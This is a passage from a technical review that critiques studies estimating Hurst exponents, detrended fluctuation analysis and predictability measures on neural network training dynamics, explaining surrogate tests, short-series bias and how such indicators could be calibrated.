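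They wanted to explain why SGD tends to end in flat minima, which often perform well on new data. From their model they derived an approximate distribution for the time the weights take to escape a minimum, which implies that escape is slower when H is larger. Simulations at H = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 agreed. However, the weights in these simulations also took longer to escape sharper minima, so the model explains the tendency toward flat minima only if high H is also linked to flatness.

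To find that link, they trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an image classifier, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with batches of 64 to 512 examples. As the batch size rose, the four largest eigenvalues of the Hessian rose and H fell. Since both changed with batch size, the experiment can't show that H and curvature are related except through batch size. A monitor based on H would have the same problem when comparing runs with different batch sizes.

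Tan and colleagues also linked a larger H to faster convergence. The theorem they cite holds for H above 0.5 and bounds the gap between a differential equation and its step-by-step approximation, which shrinks with the step size η roughly as η^(2H−1). It does not bound how quickly training reaches a minimum. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026) measured that speed directly by adding fractional Gaussian noise to gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, and found that convergence was slower when H was larger.

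### Rescaled-range analysis

Tan and colleagues estimated H with a version of Hurst's own method, rescaled-range or R/S analysis:

1. Cut the series into blocks of length n.
2. In each block, subtract the block's mean and take the running total of the deviations.
3. Find the range R, the highest value of the running total minus the lowest.
4. Divide R by S, the standard deviation of the values in the block.
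5. Average R/S over all the blocks.
6. Repeat for many values of n, plot log(R/S) against log n, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the estimate of H.

Dividing by S removes the scale of the data, so multiplying every value by ten does not change R/S. It also limits the slope, because R/S can never exceed n/2. For a random walk, R/S grows in proportion to n, so the slope is 1, whereas detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) gives 1.5.

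The estimator was tested on two kinds of artificial data. The first test used 100 values of H drawn between 0 and 1, with 1,000 fractional series of 10,000 points for each. The estimates were accurate in the middle of the range, but too low for true values below 0.2 or above 0.8. The second test used independent values from Lévy-stable distributions, whose tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite. For 100 values of the tail index, again with 1,000 series of 10,000 points each, the average estimate stayed near 0.5.

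This exponent is better calibrated than many, but the calibration applies only to series of similar length analyzed with the same windows. For independent Gaussian values, an exact formula gives an expected R/S of 3.02 in windows of 10 values, 11.5 in windows of 100 and 38.5 in windows of 1,000. The log-log slope, which estimates H, is 0.58 between the first two sizes and 0.53 between the last two, although the true H is 0.5. An estimate of 0.55 from a series of 1,000 values is therefore not evidence of memory.

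For their measurements on real networks, Tan and colleagues used plain SGD, with five random seeds per model. Every 100 iterations they collected 1,000 noise vectors from different batches and calculated H, and they averaged the last ten values for each run's result. H fell as the batch size increased and rose as the learning rate increased. The same pattern held when they added momentum or weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) in training ResNet18, another image classifier. Momentum raised H, while weight decay made little difference. They also found values far from 0.5 in a recurrent network trained on text and in a vision transformer.

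### Steps, batches or weights

A Hurst exponent describes an ordered series, but the paper doesn't state whether this series runs over training steps, over batches at fixed weights, or over the entries of a single noise vector. The exponent would measure memory in training only in the first case.

The procedure computes each estimate from 1,000 noise vectors collected at a single iteration and repeats this every 100 iterations, so it does not fit a series over training steps. The paper's first figure, which shows smooth noise paths at a batch size of 64 and jagged ones at 512, also uses noise from only the last iteration.

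There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that gradient noise has long memory over steps. If the training program draws each batch independently, the noise at any step has an average of zero given everything that happened before. The covariance between the noise at two different steps is therefore zero, as long as the variance is finite. The size of the noise may still change slowly as the weights move, but its values have no linear correlation. Drawing without replacement adds a slight anti-correlation, which Kühn and Rosenow measured over 20,000 steps and found to be confined to a single epoch. Neither way of drawing batches produces the positive, slowly decaying correlation that an H above 0.5 requires.

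If the series instead runs over the 1,000 batches, with the weights fixed and the batches drawn independently, then the noise vectors are independent and H must be 0.5 whatever the batch size or learning rate. The first figure suggests this reading. According to its caption, each path combines two dimensions of the noise and looks like a straight line when one of them is near zero, which makes sense if the axes are two weights and each batch adds a step. But with independent batches, estimates far from 0.5 would mean that something was wrong with the estimator.

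If the series runs over the entries of a noise vector, Hurst exponents far from 0.5 are easy to explain. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is, for one training example, the product of an error term for i and the activation of j. Programs usually store all the weights into one output next to each other, in a row. ReLU activations are never negative, so with ReLU inputs the gradients in a row all have the same sign or are zero. Averaging over a batch weakens this pattern but does not remove it. The running total then climbs or falls steadily along the row, which raises the slope of the R/S plot. Differences in gradient size between layers would distort the slope further.

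A Hurst exponent H computed across the entries of the gradient noise vector depends on the order in which the program stores the weights. Reordering a network's hidden units, together with their connections, leaves its outputs and training unchanged but rearranges the noise vector, which can change H. Shuffling the entries would test whether weights stored near each other have related noise. If H fell to 0.5 after the shuffle, that would confirm that they do, but it would not be evidence about how long a disturbance lasts in training.

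The interpretation of the hyperparameter results also depends on whether the series runs over batches or over weights. The definition of gradient noise includes neither the learning rate nor the momentum, so at fixed weights these settings can affect H only through which weights training reached. Batch size does affect the noise, but according to Kühn and Rosenow's formula it multiplies the whole covariance matrix by a single factor, and R/S removes such factors. The trends that Tan and colleagues report may well reflect real differences between the trained networks, but they are not evidence that small batches or high learning rates lengthen the memory of the noise.

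### Ruling out independence does not establish long memory

The argument from H would be incomplete even if the series did run over training steps. Tan and colleagues reasoned that because independent noise gives 0.5 and their estimates differ from 0.5, fractional Brownian motion describes the noise well. They compared their data with independent Gaussian and independent Lévy-stable noise, but not with any short-memory process.

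In a short-memory series, the ratio of R/S to its value for independent data grows with window length, then levels off at about √(1 + 2Σρ(k)). The slope is above 0.5 while the ratio grows and returns to 0.5 once it levels off. For an autoregressive series with a correlation time of 100 steps, the ratio reaches 14, and a line fitted to a record of 10,000 steps includes most of that growth.

The comparison with Lévy-stable noise has a similar gap, because a Hurst estimate away from 0.5 counts against independence but not against heavy tails. Noise can be both heavy-tailed and correlated, so the tails need a separate test. Tan and colleagues applied two normality tests to ResNet18's noise, which failed them increasingly as training progressed. But the model they proposed, fractional Gaussian noise, is Gaussian by definition, so this result counts against it as well. Pooling many weights could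 weaken this objection, because a mixture of Gaussian values with different variances also fails a normality test.

Neuroscience offers an example of the mistake. In *An integrate-and-fire model to generate spike trains with long-range dependence*, Richard, Orio and Tanré (2017) studied the intervals between a neuron's electrical spikes, for which many experimenters had reported long memory. They simulated a neuron whose next state depends only on its present one and whose correlations decay exponentially. When they added a slow, noisy adaptation variable, the intervals appeared long-range dependent under R/S analysis and DFA, although H returns to 0.5 in long enough records. They attribute this appearance to non-stationarity, meaning that the intervals' statistical properties changed over the record.

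### What each kind of surrogate tests

Gradient noise is unlikely to have long memory, but the loss, the weights and the average activations all have correlations that need explaining. A surrogate test on any of these series starts from a null hypothesis, a statement about the process that the analyst hopes to reject. The analyst generates artificial series for which the statement is true, computes their Hurst exponents exactly as for the real series, and checks whether the real exponent differs clearly from theirs. If it does, the test gives evidence against that particular null hypothesis only.

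| Surrogate | What it keeps | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | The distribution of values | The values are independent | Some dependence, of any length |
| Shuffled blocks of length b | The distribution, and the order within blocks | Dependence does not reach far beyond b | Dependence over more than about b steps |
| Fourier surrogates | The spectrum, and so the autocorrelation | The process is linear, Gaussian and stationary | Nonlinearity, non-Gaussian values or changing statistics |
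| Series simulated from a fitted short-memory model | The model's short-term correlations | A short-memory process of that form produced the series | Something that this short-memory model lacks |

Shuffling is the most common way to make surrogate data, and it gives the easiest test to pass. Richard and colleagues shuffled each simulated spike train 100 times and plotted the mean exponent with a band of two standard deviations on either side. They rightly treat a series that falls inside the band as doubtful evidence of long memory, but falling outside it shows only that the series is correlated. For example, the single weight from the quadratic model with a correlation time of 100 steps has no long-range dependence, yet DFA over windows of 100 to 2,500 steps gives a slope of 1.02. Its shuffled copies have slopes near 0.5, so it passes the test easily.

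Shuffling blocks is a little more informative. Shuffling one-epoch blocks, for instance, tests whether correlation extends across many epochs. However, a short-memory process with a long correlation time will still pass this test.

To make a Fourier surrogate, the program computes the Fourier transform of the series, replaces the phase of each frequency with a random angle while keeping its amplitude, and transforms back. Keeping the amplitudes preserves the spectrum and therefore the autocorrelation, so the surrogate has the same linear memory as the original, whether short or long. The fluctuations that DFA measures also depend on the autocorrelation, so surrogates of the 100-step weight and of true 1/f noise will both have slopes near 1.0. Fractional Gaussian noise, which can have long memory, satisfies the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it is not evidence against long memory, nor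 is rejecting it evidence in favor. These surrogates are useful for testing for nonlinear structure, with a statistic that responds to it.

To test whether a record has long memory or only short memory, the analyst fits a short-memory autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model to it, simulates series of the same length, and runs them through the same estimator with the same windows. For the 100-step weight, the simulated slopes would centre on about 1.02, and the test would correctly find nothing unusual. Drawing the simulated noise from the model's residuals preserves any heavy tails, so heavy tails alone do not cause a rejection.

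The result of this test depends on how many terms the model has. A model with too few, such as a first-order model of training with momentum, is easy to reject even if the series has no long memory, while a model with very many terms is almost never rejected. The analyst should therefore choose the order by an information criterion before looking at the exponent, and should also run the reverse test, with series simulated from a fitted long-memory model. If the real exponent is typical of the simulated ones in both tests, the record is too short to show whether the series has long memory.

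An analyst can rerun training with batches drawn with replacement, as Kühn and Rosenow did. Drawing a second, independent batch at every step of the original run would give a closer comparison. The gradient noise from these batches comes from the same sequence of weights and changes in size and shape in the same way, but it has no dependence created by the order of the batches. This requires one additional gradient computation per step.

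### Counting surrogates

The simplest way to decide whether the real exponent stands out is to rank it. If the null hypothesis is true, the real series is one more draw from the same source as the M surrogates, and each of the M + 1 exponents is equally likely to be the largest. The probability that the real one comes first is

1/(M + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, the real exponent has a 1/(M + 1) chance of exceeding those of all M surrogates. With 19 surrogates this is 1 in 20, so rejecting the null hypothesis only when the real exponent exceeds all 19 gives a one-sided test at the 5% level. If an unusually low exponent also counts, the probability of a false rejection doubles to 2/(M + 1), and the test needs 39 surrogates. These are minimum numbers, and using more makes the result depend less on any single surrogate. With 199, a one-sided test at the same level rejects when the real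 exponent is among the ten largest of the 200 values.

A rank test does not require the exponents to follow any particular distribution, whereas a band of two standard deviations assumes they are roughly Gaussian. The test's stated significance level is exact for shuffled values, apart from ties, but only approximate for a fitted model, because the analyst estimated its parameters from the same record. The level also applies to each test separately, so checking 40 layers at the 5% level will produce two rejections on average even if no layer has any memory.

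### Changing statistics can cause a rejection

Every null hypothesis in the table includes the assumption that the process's statistical properties stay constant over time. Timmer, in *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* (1998), asked how large a change in them would make the Fourier test reject an otherwise linear, Gaussian process. He started with a second-order autoregressive process that oscillates with a period of about 10 steps and whose correlations decay over about 50. He then varied either its amplitude or its period in a slow 250-step cycle, generated 50 surrogates of 8,192 points for each setting, and compared them with the original using a version of the correlation dimension, a statistic from chaos theory.

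With constant amplitude and period, the test did not reject the null hypothesis. The results were borderline when the amplitude varied by 10% or 20%, and the test clearly rejected at the 5% level when it varied by 30%. Varying the period by 15% also led to rejection. Both kinds of variation are hard to see in a plot of the series, and the variation in amplitude is not visible in the spectrum. Timmer used one realization for each setting because the statistic took a lot of computation, but further realizations gave similar results. The process was linear with slowly changing parameters, so an analyst who took these rejections as a sign of chaos would have been wrong.

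Training routinely changes by more than this. In the quadratic model, the standard deviation of a weight is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate shrinks it by a factor of 3.2. A 30% variation in Timmer's sense changes the amplitude by a factor of only 1.9 between its lowest and highest points. With momentum of 0.9, the direction that oscillates with a period of about 70 steps slows by 15% when the learning rate falls by 18%. Timmer's percentages don't apply to DFA or R/S analysis, but with those methods too, a rejection may be due to any part of the null hypothesis, including stationarity.

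H may also change during training. *Multi-Fractional Brownian Motion and SGD* (2025), a project page that presents no data, reports such a change in the exponent fitted to SGD and suggests modeling H as a function of time. The estimate could equally change because the learning rate or curvature changes in a process that has short memory throughout.

Richard and colleagues recommend testing for stationarity before interpreting an exponent, and they use several tests because each detects different kinds of change. One test divides the record into windows and compares the distribution of values in every pair. It assumes independent values, so it will reject stationarity too often if the values in a training series are correlated. Two other tests check whether the spectrum changes over time. Richard and colleagues applied these two to 50 simulations of each model and checked whether the p-values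 were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for a stationary process. Fifty training runs with different seeds would allow the same check for a small network. The researchers advise against KPSS, a popular test from economics, because it performed badly on fractional noise, which is stationary.

For a single large run, an analyst can build the learning-rate schedule into the surrogates instead of splitting the record by learning rate. The analyst simulates a short-memory series whose noise level and correlation time follow the recorded learning rate, then tests whether the schedule and short memory together can explain the exponent.

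### A null hypothesis about which weights move together

In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) calibrated more carefully against chance but studied a different question, which was how well the recent movement of the weights predicts their movement in the near future. They trained 30 combinations of network and optimizer on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and saved the weights every epoch. They also used the public checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, of three Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. From a chosen checkpoint, they looked back five updates and forward five.

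Two of their measures illustrate the method. Sign agreement is the share of weights that move in the same direction over the next five checkpoints as in their last update. The residual ratio is the length of the part of the future movement that lies outside the space spanned by the last five updates, divided by the length of the whole movement. A low ratio means that the future movement is largely a combination of recent updates.

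Chance alone produces many low ratios. In a group of 16 weights, five past updates span 5 of 16 dimensions, so a future movement in a random direction has a residual ratio of about √(11/16) = 0.83, with considerable scatter. Wang and colleagues found ratios below 0.7 in 31.2% of the groups in the large weight matrices, but chance would account for about 25 of those percentage points.

The program estimates the chance rate by permutation. It keeps the full history of every weight, randomly reassigns the weights to groups of the same sizes, and recalculates the residual ratios. For the calibrated version of the measure, it replaces the fixed threshold of 0.7 with the value that only 5% of the permuted groups fall below. Each threshold is based on at least 200 permuted groups. The null hypothesis is that it makes no difference which weights share a group, and a rejection means that the members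 of real groups move together. Long memory in individual weights would not cause a rejection, because the permutation preserves it.

The permutation exposed an artifact in a comparison of architectures. When weights were grouped in 16s by storage order, a ResNet appeared more predictable than a vision transformer. After permutation, the transformer appeared more predictable or the two were level in all 24 comparisons. Permuting removed 66% to 87% of the ResNet's score but only 6% to 18% of the transformer's. Nearly all of the ResNet's loss came from its 3 × 3 filters, whose nine weights are stored side by side. Neighbouring weights therefore move together in some layers, and their storage order can determine which network looks more predictable. A Hurst exponent computed along the entries of a noise vector would be subject to the same effect.

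Another artifact arose because the program counted weights that moved in neither interval as agreeing in sign. In AlexNet trained with two adaptive optimizers, up to 69% of the weights moved in neither interval, and sign agreement exceeded the researchers' reference curve by 0.28 and 0.22. Excluding these weights reduced the excess to less than 0.01.

In both kinds of training, biases and normalization parameters were more predictable than the large weight matrices. They had higher sign agreement in 29 of 32 trajectories, and an explicit linear predictor fitted by the researchers predicted them better in all 32. Within the large matrices, about 6% of the groups were markedly more predictable than the rest, but most of these groups changed from one checkpoint to another. In the smallest Pythia model, sign agreement in the large matrices soon fell below 0.5, so a weight that had just risen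 was more likely to fall than to rise again.

That last result looks like a discovery about memory, but a process with no memory at all would produce it. Suppose a weight fluctuates around a fixed minimum and its values at successive checkpoints are independent. Its last update is w(0) − w(−1) and its next movement is w(5) − w(0). The value w(0) enters the two with opposite signs, which gives them a correlation of −½. For Gaussian values, the formula that Wang and colleagues use to relate correlation to sign agreement then yields

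1 − arccos(−½)/π = 1/3

If the weight follows a first-order autoregressive process instead, the agreement lies between 1/3 and 1/2 and approaches 1/2 as the correlation time grows. The reference value of 0.5 is correct for independent updates, as in a random walk, but not for independent weights. Wang and colleagues suggest a possible connection with this kind of return to a mean.

The paper states that its measures miss long-memory and strongly nonlinear dependence. The measures also compare a prediction with what the weights did next, so each checkpoint's reading is available only five checkpoints later, or 5,000 steps for Pythia. Sign agreement closely followed the state of the optimization, with a correlation of 0.98 with how directly the weights were moving. However, optimizers with good final accuracy had both high and low predictability, so higher predictability did not mean better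 training. None of the runs was labelled for harmful behaviour. Every analysis excluded the two runs that failed outright, an MLP and an AlexNet trained with momentum of 0.95, so the results do not show how the measures behave when training goes wrong.

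## A fluctuation exponent estimated from 25 to 58 epochs

La Quang and colleagues define their series more clearly than Tan and colleagues did. At the end of each epoch, they passed a batch of validation images through the network and averaged the activations in each of four layers, which gave one number per layer per epoch. They applied detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) to each layer's series and averaged the four slopes into a single exponent, H. A full run gives 25 to 58 points per series. The standard error of a DFA slope is already about 0.1 at 500 points, according to Kantelhardt's figures.

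The experiments used nine image classifiers, each trained once. Six were trained on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes of photographs, and three on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder. None of the runs involved harmful behaviour.

### A score centred on 0.7

La Quang and colleagues convert H into what they call an integration score:

score = exp[−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.1²)]

The score, exp(−(H − 0.7)²/0.02), is 1 at H = 0.7 and falls on both sides. At H = 0.47 it is about 0.07, roughly one-fourteenth of its maximum. An estimation error of 0.1 can also change the score substantially, since it is 0.14 at H = 0.5 and 0.61 at H = 0.6. The score doesn't distinguish no memory (H = 0.5) from strong persistence (H = 0.9), because both score 0.14.

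The constants 0.7 and 0.1 have little support even for the waking brain, which they are supposed to describe. La Quang and colleagues attribute them to *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (Ugail and Howard, 2025), a paper on EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. That paper describes the centre only as close to the typical exponent of wakeful EEG, without giving a number, and its results for simulated EEG imply a centre far from 0.7. Simulated wakefulness had H = 0.386 and scored 0.977, while simulated non-REM sleep had H = 0.808 and scored 0.001. Those scores fit a centre of 0.36 and a width of 0.12. A centre of 0.7 and a width of 0.1 would reverse the order, giving sleep 0.56 and wakefulness 0.01. The only real EEG in the paper came from one person on one night.

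### The gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main result is that mean scores were much higher for the CIFAR-10 runs (0.83 to 0.98) than for the CIFAR-100 runs (0.06 to 0.30). The last column of the table gives the H calculated from each score, for reasons given below. These values are approximate because each score is an average over epochs.

| Network | Dataset | Epochs | Mean score | Implied H |
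|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.830 | 0.61 or 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.880 | 0.62 or 0.78 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 27 | 0.852 | 0.62 or 0.78 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 27 | 0.951 | 0.65 or 0.75 |
| Vision transformer (pretrained) | CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.980 | 0.67 or 0.73 |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 38 | 0.931 | 0.64 or 0.76 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 55 | 0.303 | 0.47 |
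| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 56 | 0.057 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 58 | 0.070 | 0.35 |

The scores average 0.904 for CIFAR-10 and 0.143 for CIFAR-100. La Quang and colleagues also recalculated both averages with different constants. With the stated centre of 0.7 and width of 0.1, they report 0.793 and 0.024, which should match the main results but don't. With a width of 0.15, they report 0.898 and 0.143, which match almost exactly, so they probably used 0.15 for the main results.

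The raw exponents support this explanation. La Quang and colleagues give a range of about 0.32 to 0.47 for the CIFAR-100 models. A width of 0.15 implies exponents of 0.34, 0.35 and 0.47, all within that range, whereas a width of 0.1 implies 0.46, 0.47 and 0.55. Applying the formula to the first three values with a width of 0.1 gives an average of 0.024, which matches the reported value. Two of the co-authors, Ugail and Howard, had used a width of 0.15 a few months earlier in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026), where they call the centre and width "heuristic hyperparameters".

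The formula exaggerates the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the raw exponents also differ. They average roughly 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for CIFAR-100, and a difference of about 0.3 is large for a Hurst exponent.

Which dataset scores higher depends on the centre. La Quang and colleagues tried four centres and four widths, and counted the datasets as separated if CIFAR-10 scored more than 0.30 higher. This held in 11 of the 16 combinations. With a centre of 0.8 and a width of 0.05, the gap was 0.28, just short of the threshold. The other four failures were all at a centre of 0.5, where CIFAR-100 scored higher (0.522 against 0.275 at a width of 0.1). With the constants that fit the simulated EEG, both CIFAR-100 ResNets would score close to 1 and every CIFAR-10 run below 0.15. All 16 combinations use the same stored exponents, so their agreement isn't evidence that the exponents are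 right or that another training run would reproduce them.

### Other differences between the two groups

Every CIFAR-10 run lasted 25 to 38 epochs and every CIFAR-100 run lasted 55 to 58, so a method that gives lower exponents for longer series would also separate the datasets. No architecture was trained on both datasets. Only the CIFAR-100 runs used randomly cropped images. They also had more time for the training program to cut the learning rate, which it does when progress stalls for ten epochs.

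No network learned both tasks, so the comparison can't be the controlled test of task difficulty, independent of architecture, that La Quang and colleagues say it is. They are more careful when they interpret the result, and say that single runs aren't enough to distinguish a limit set by the task from a coincidence of depth, learning rate and training duration.

ResNet-152, the longest CIFAR-10 run, scored higher than both 25-epoch runs, which is some evidence against run length as the explanation. But that is one run, with scores missing for its early epochs, and a higher score only means that H is closer to 0.7, whether above or below it.

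### How far off DFA can be on short series

No known formula gives the sampling error of a DFA slope (Weron, *Estimating long range dependence*), so analysts have to simulate it. *How to improve accuracy for DFA technique* (Stringhi and Figini, 2016) reports 40,000 estimates at each of several series lengths, all from uncorrelated values, for which H is 0.5. With 60 points, about the length of the CIFAR-100 runs, the estimates averaged 0.490 with a standard deviation of 0.184. The standard deviation fell to 0.116 with 120 points. The range within one standard deviation of the 60-point average, 0.31 to 0.67, includes all three CIFAR-100 exponents and possibly most of the CIFAR-10 ones.

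La Quang and colleagues averaged over four layers, which would halve the error if the layers fluctuated independently but hardly reduce it if they moved together. If we apply the 60-point figure to all nine runs, the difference of 0.3 between the groups is about 4.6 standard errors for independent layers and 2.3 for layers that move together. Both multiples are somewhat too high, because the shorter CIFAR-10 series have larger errors. Chance could therefore explain the difference, but a systematic effect of the task, the training or the estimator is more likely.

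One systematic error comes from small windows. For uncorrelated values with a variance of 1, the expected squared fluctuation in a window of n points is

F²(n) = (n² − 4) / (15n)

For large n this grows in proportion to n, which gives the correct slope of 0.5. But between windows of 4 and 8 points it rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.66. La Quang and colleagues do not report their window sizes. If they doubled the window from 4 points up to half the record, a 25-epoch run would have windows of 4 and 8, and a 55-epoch run would have 4, 8 and 16. Uncorrelated values would then give a slope of 0.66 in the shorter run and 0.60 in the longer one. This shift is in the same direction as the reported gap but only a fifth of its size. *Consistency of detrended fluctuation analysis* (2016) describes a correction for this bias, but it depends on the true H, which the analyst doesn't know.

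According to *Blocks adjustment* (2007), leaving out the small windows nearly eliminates the bias but greatly increases the variance, while leaving out large windows reduces the variance and adds bias. A record of 25 points has few windows that can be left out at either end of the size range.

The estimator can also exaggerate the difference between high and low exponents. *Fractal Analysis of Human Gait Variability via Stride Interval Time Series* (Phinyomark, Larracy and Scheme, 2020) tested DFA on artificial series of 16 to 1,024 points with known H. Estimates were too low for H below 0.6 and slightly too high above it, and both bias and spread grew sharply in series shorter than 128 points. The paper suggests that this bias helps DFA distinguish groups of walkers by exaggerating the difference between them. Keeping the average error below 0.05 required more than 1,024 points. The CIFAR-100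 exponents lie below 0.6 and the CIFAR-10 exponents above it, so the same bias would widen the gap between the datasets.

Drift in the activations is harder to assess. Mangalam and Likens (2025), in *Precision in Brief*, added linear and quadratic trends to artificial series and found that both raised the DFA estimate, more so in longer series. If drift per epoch were equal, the longer CIFAR-100 runs should therefore have higher exponents, but the reported result is the opposite. However, activations probably change fastest early in training, and that phase takes up a larger share of a 25-epoch run. The low CIFAR-100 exponents are also puzzling because one would not expect values below 0.5 from activations that drift as a network learns.

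Comparisons within a dataset are weaker still. La Quang and colleagues interpret VGG-16's higher score on CIFAR-100 as partial integration, a structured but incomplete state. VGG-16's raw exponent is about 0.12 above those of the two ResNets. In *Hurst-Kolmogorov Process is a More Reliable and Statistically Powerful Alternative*, Mylonas, Wiles and colleagues (2026) calculated how many walkers a study would need to detect a difference of that size using DFA. It would need 80 per group with one 50-point series per person, or 25 per group with four series averaged per person. The CIFAR-100 comparison has one VGG-16 run and two ResNet runs.

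La Quang and colleagues acknowledge that DFA normally needs hundreds to thousands of points, and they ask readers to treat the scores as coarse indicators of the direction of correlation. They also call repetition with several seeds the most important missing element. The ± values beside their scores describe variation between epochs of a single run, so they don't measure variation between seeds. Even the direction of correlation is uncertain at these lengths, because uncorrelated series of 60 points often give slopes well above or below 0.5.

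The 2026 language-model study by Ugail and Howard has longer series but uses short windows. They recorded activations in GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, as it generated 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and used windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens. By the formula above, uncorrelated values would give a slope of about 0.56 over these windows. The reported average slopes were between 0.67 and 0.72 in all five conditions, which included reasoning prompts, repetition and a deliberately damaged model. There is some correlation between nearby tokens, but these windows are too short to show whether it is long-range.

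### An early sign of convergence

La Quang and colleagues also hypothesize that the volatility of a stability index can predict convergence. The index combines the integration score with metastability, a measure of how much the synchrony between layers varies. Its volatility is its standard deviation over the last five epochs. In DenseNet-121, volatility fell below 0.30 at epoch 15, seven epochs before accuracy levelled off. They say that a single run can't show whether this lead is a coincidence.

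The lead depends on a threshold chosen after the runs finished. DenseNet-121 crosses a threshold of 0.25 at epoch 24, two epochs after the plateau. The paper's text lists epoch 15 for all three thresholds tested, but its table lists epoch 24 for the lowest.

With the threshold at 0.30, three more runs crossed it before their plateaus: MobileNetV2 by 10 epochs, ResNet-101 by 15 and VGG-16 by 25. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 never crossed it. The pretrained transformer crossed it nine epochs after its plateau, and its volatility later rose to 1.30. VGG-16 finished training at 0.68, more than twice the threshold, so a first crossing does not mean that the index has settled.

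The plateau dates are questionable too. The paper gives one for five networks trained from scratch, and in all five, accuracy levelled off exactly three epochs before training ended (at epoch 22 of 25 twice, 24 of 27, 52 of 55 and 55 of 58). The plateau date may therefore reflect when training stopped, for example because a rule ended each run after three epochs without improvement. A lead measured to that date tends to be longer in a longer run, and the two longest leads come from CIFAR-100.

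The most serious problem for a monitor is that the index uses information from the end of the run. The paper's min-max normalisation subtracts a component's lowest value over the whole run and divides by its range, neither of which is known at epoch 15. La Quang and colleagues acknowledge that this step is not available in real time.

The published figures seem to come from a different normalisation, with the same problem. After min-max normalisation the index would lie between 0 and 1, and five such values can't have a standard deviation above 0.55, yet the reported volatility reaches 1.30. The figures fit z-scores instead, which subtract a component's mean over the run and divide by its standard deviation. The average of two z-scores with correlation r has a standard deviation of

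√[(1 + r)/2]

This formula reproduces the reported standard deviation of the index to within 0.001 for six of the nine runs. Z-scores also depend on later epochs, because they are divided by the standard deviation of the whole run. If the rest of the run is calm, early fluctuations look larger, so part of the fall in volatility can come from epochs that had not yet happened.

The formula may also explain why DenseNet-121 crossed the threshold so clearly. Its two components had a correlation of −0.371, so they partly cancelled, and the index had a standard deviation of only 0.56 over the run. In ResNet-18 the correlation was 0.777 and the standard deviation was 0.94. The threshold of 0.30 is about half of DenseNet-121's standard deviation but only a third of ResNet-18's, so the variation in ResNet-18's index would have to shrink much more, relative to its usual level, to cross it.

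The volatility curve for DenseNet-121 starts at epoch 5, and a five-epoch window ending there needs an index value for epoch 1. Each layer's series has only one value at that point, and DFA can't estimate an exponent from one value. The early index values must therefore use later epochs or come from some other series, such as the activations within a single epoch.

A live version would have to normalise with the epochs seen so far, or with constants fixed on earlier runs, and its lead would have to be remeasured. It would also need an exponent that can be updated as training proceeds. *Typical Algorithms for Estimating Hurst Exponent of Time Sequence* (2023), a review of 13 estimation methods, found none acceptable for online use.

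### Calibrating at the real lengths

The easiest test needs no new training. La Quang and colleagues could cut the CIFAR-100 series to their first 25 epochs, recompute the exponents with the same windows, and compare them with the 25-epoch CIFAR-10 runs. If the gap disappeared, series length or the early phase of training would explain it. Repeating the comparison with the last 25 epochs would help to tell these apart. If the gap disappeared again, length would be the likelier cause, and if it didn't, the early phase would be. If the gap remained in both comparisons, the cause would have to be something else, such as the dataset, the architecture or the cropped images.

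Simulation would show how much of the gap the estimator could produce by itself. *Significance of trends in gait dynamics*, a study of walking, provides a convenient model: *Significance of trends in gait dynamics* describes 500 artificial series at each of two known exponents, 0.40 and 0.75, cut into windows of 40 to 260 points. These exponents happen to be close to the averages for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. For the classifiers, the calibration would go as follows:

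1. Generate at least 1,000 artificial runs at each real length from 25 to 58 points, with H between 0.3 and 0.9. Give each run four layers, with the correlation between layers copied from the real data.
2. Generate a second set with only short memory, and a third with uncorrelated noise around the kind of drift seen in the real activations.
3. Put every series through the original code, with the same windows and the same scoring formula.
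4. Record the average and spread of H and of the score at each length, and count how often runs with the same true H produce a gap as large as the one between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Mangalam and Likens recommend a Bayesian estimator for short series, but it would need the second and third sets too. It assumes a long-memory model and finds the H that fits best, so it can't show whether that model is right. They recommend it for series of at least 64 points, and the longest run here has 58.

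Isolating the effect of the dataset would require new training runs. Each architecture should be trained on both datasets with several seeds, and the number of epochs, image processing and learning-rate schedule should be the same in every run. The variation between seeds would give the error bars that the published scores lack.

Recording activations at every training step would give even a 25-epoch run about 2,450 points, since an epoch takes 98 steps with 50,000 training images and batches of 512. *Assessing the Temporal Organization of Walking Variability*, a set of consensus guidelines, puts the minimum for reliable DFA at 500 to 600 points. But the resulting exponent would describe memory over tens or hundreds of steps, so it would need its own calibration and could not confirm the published values.

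## Power-law exponents of gradient noise and weight matrices

Some proposed indicators describe how often extreme values occur, regardless of their order in time. A distribution has a power-law tail with tail index a if the probability of exceeding x falls as x^(−a) for large x. A smaller a means more frequent extremes. The probability density then falls as x^(−α), with α = a + 1. Papers on gradient noise usually report a and papers on weight matrices usually report α, but many papers use the symbol α for either one. Both differ from the slope α in detrended fluctuation analysis. The variance is infinite when a is below 2, or equivalently α is below 3.

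### Gradient noise with infinite variance

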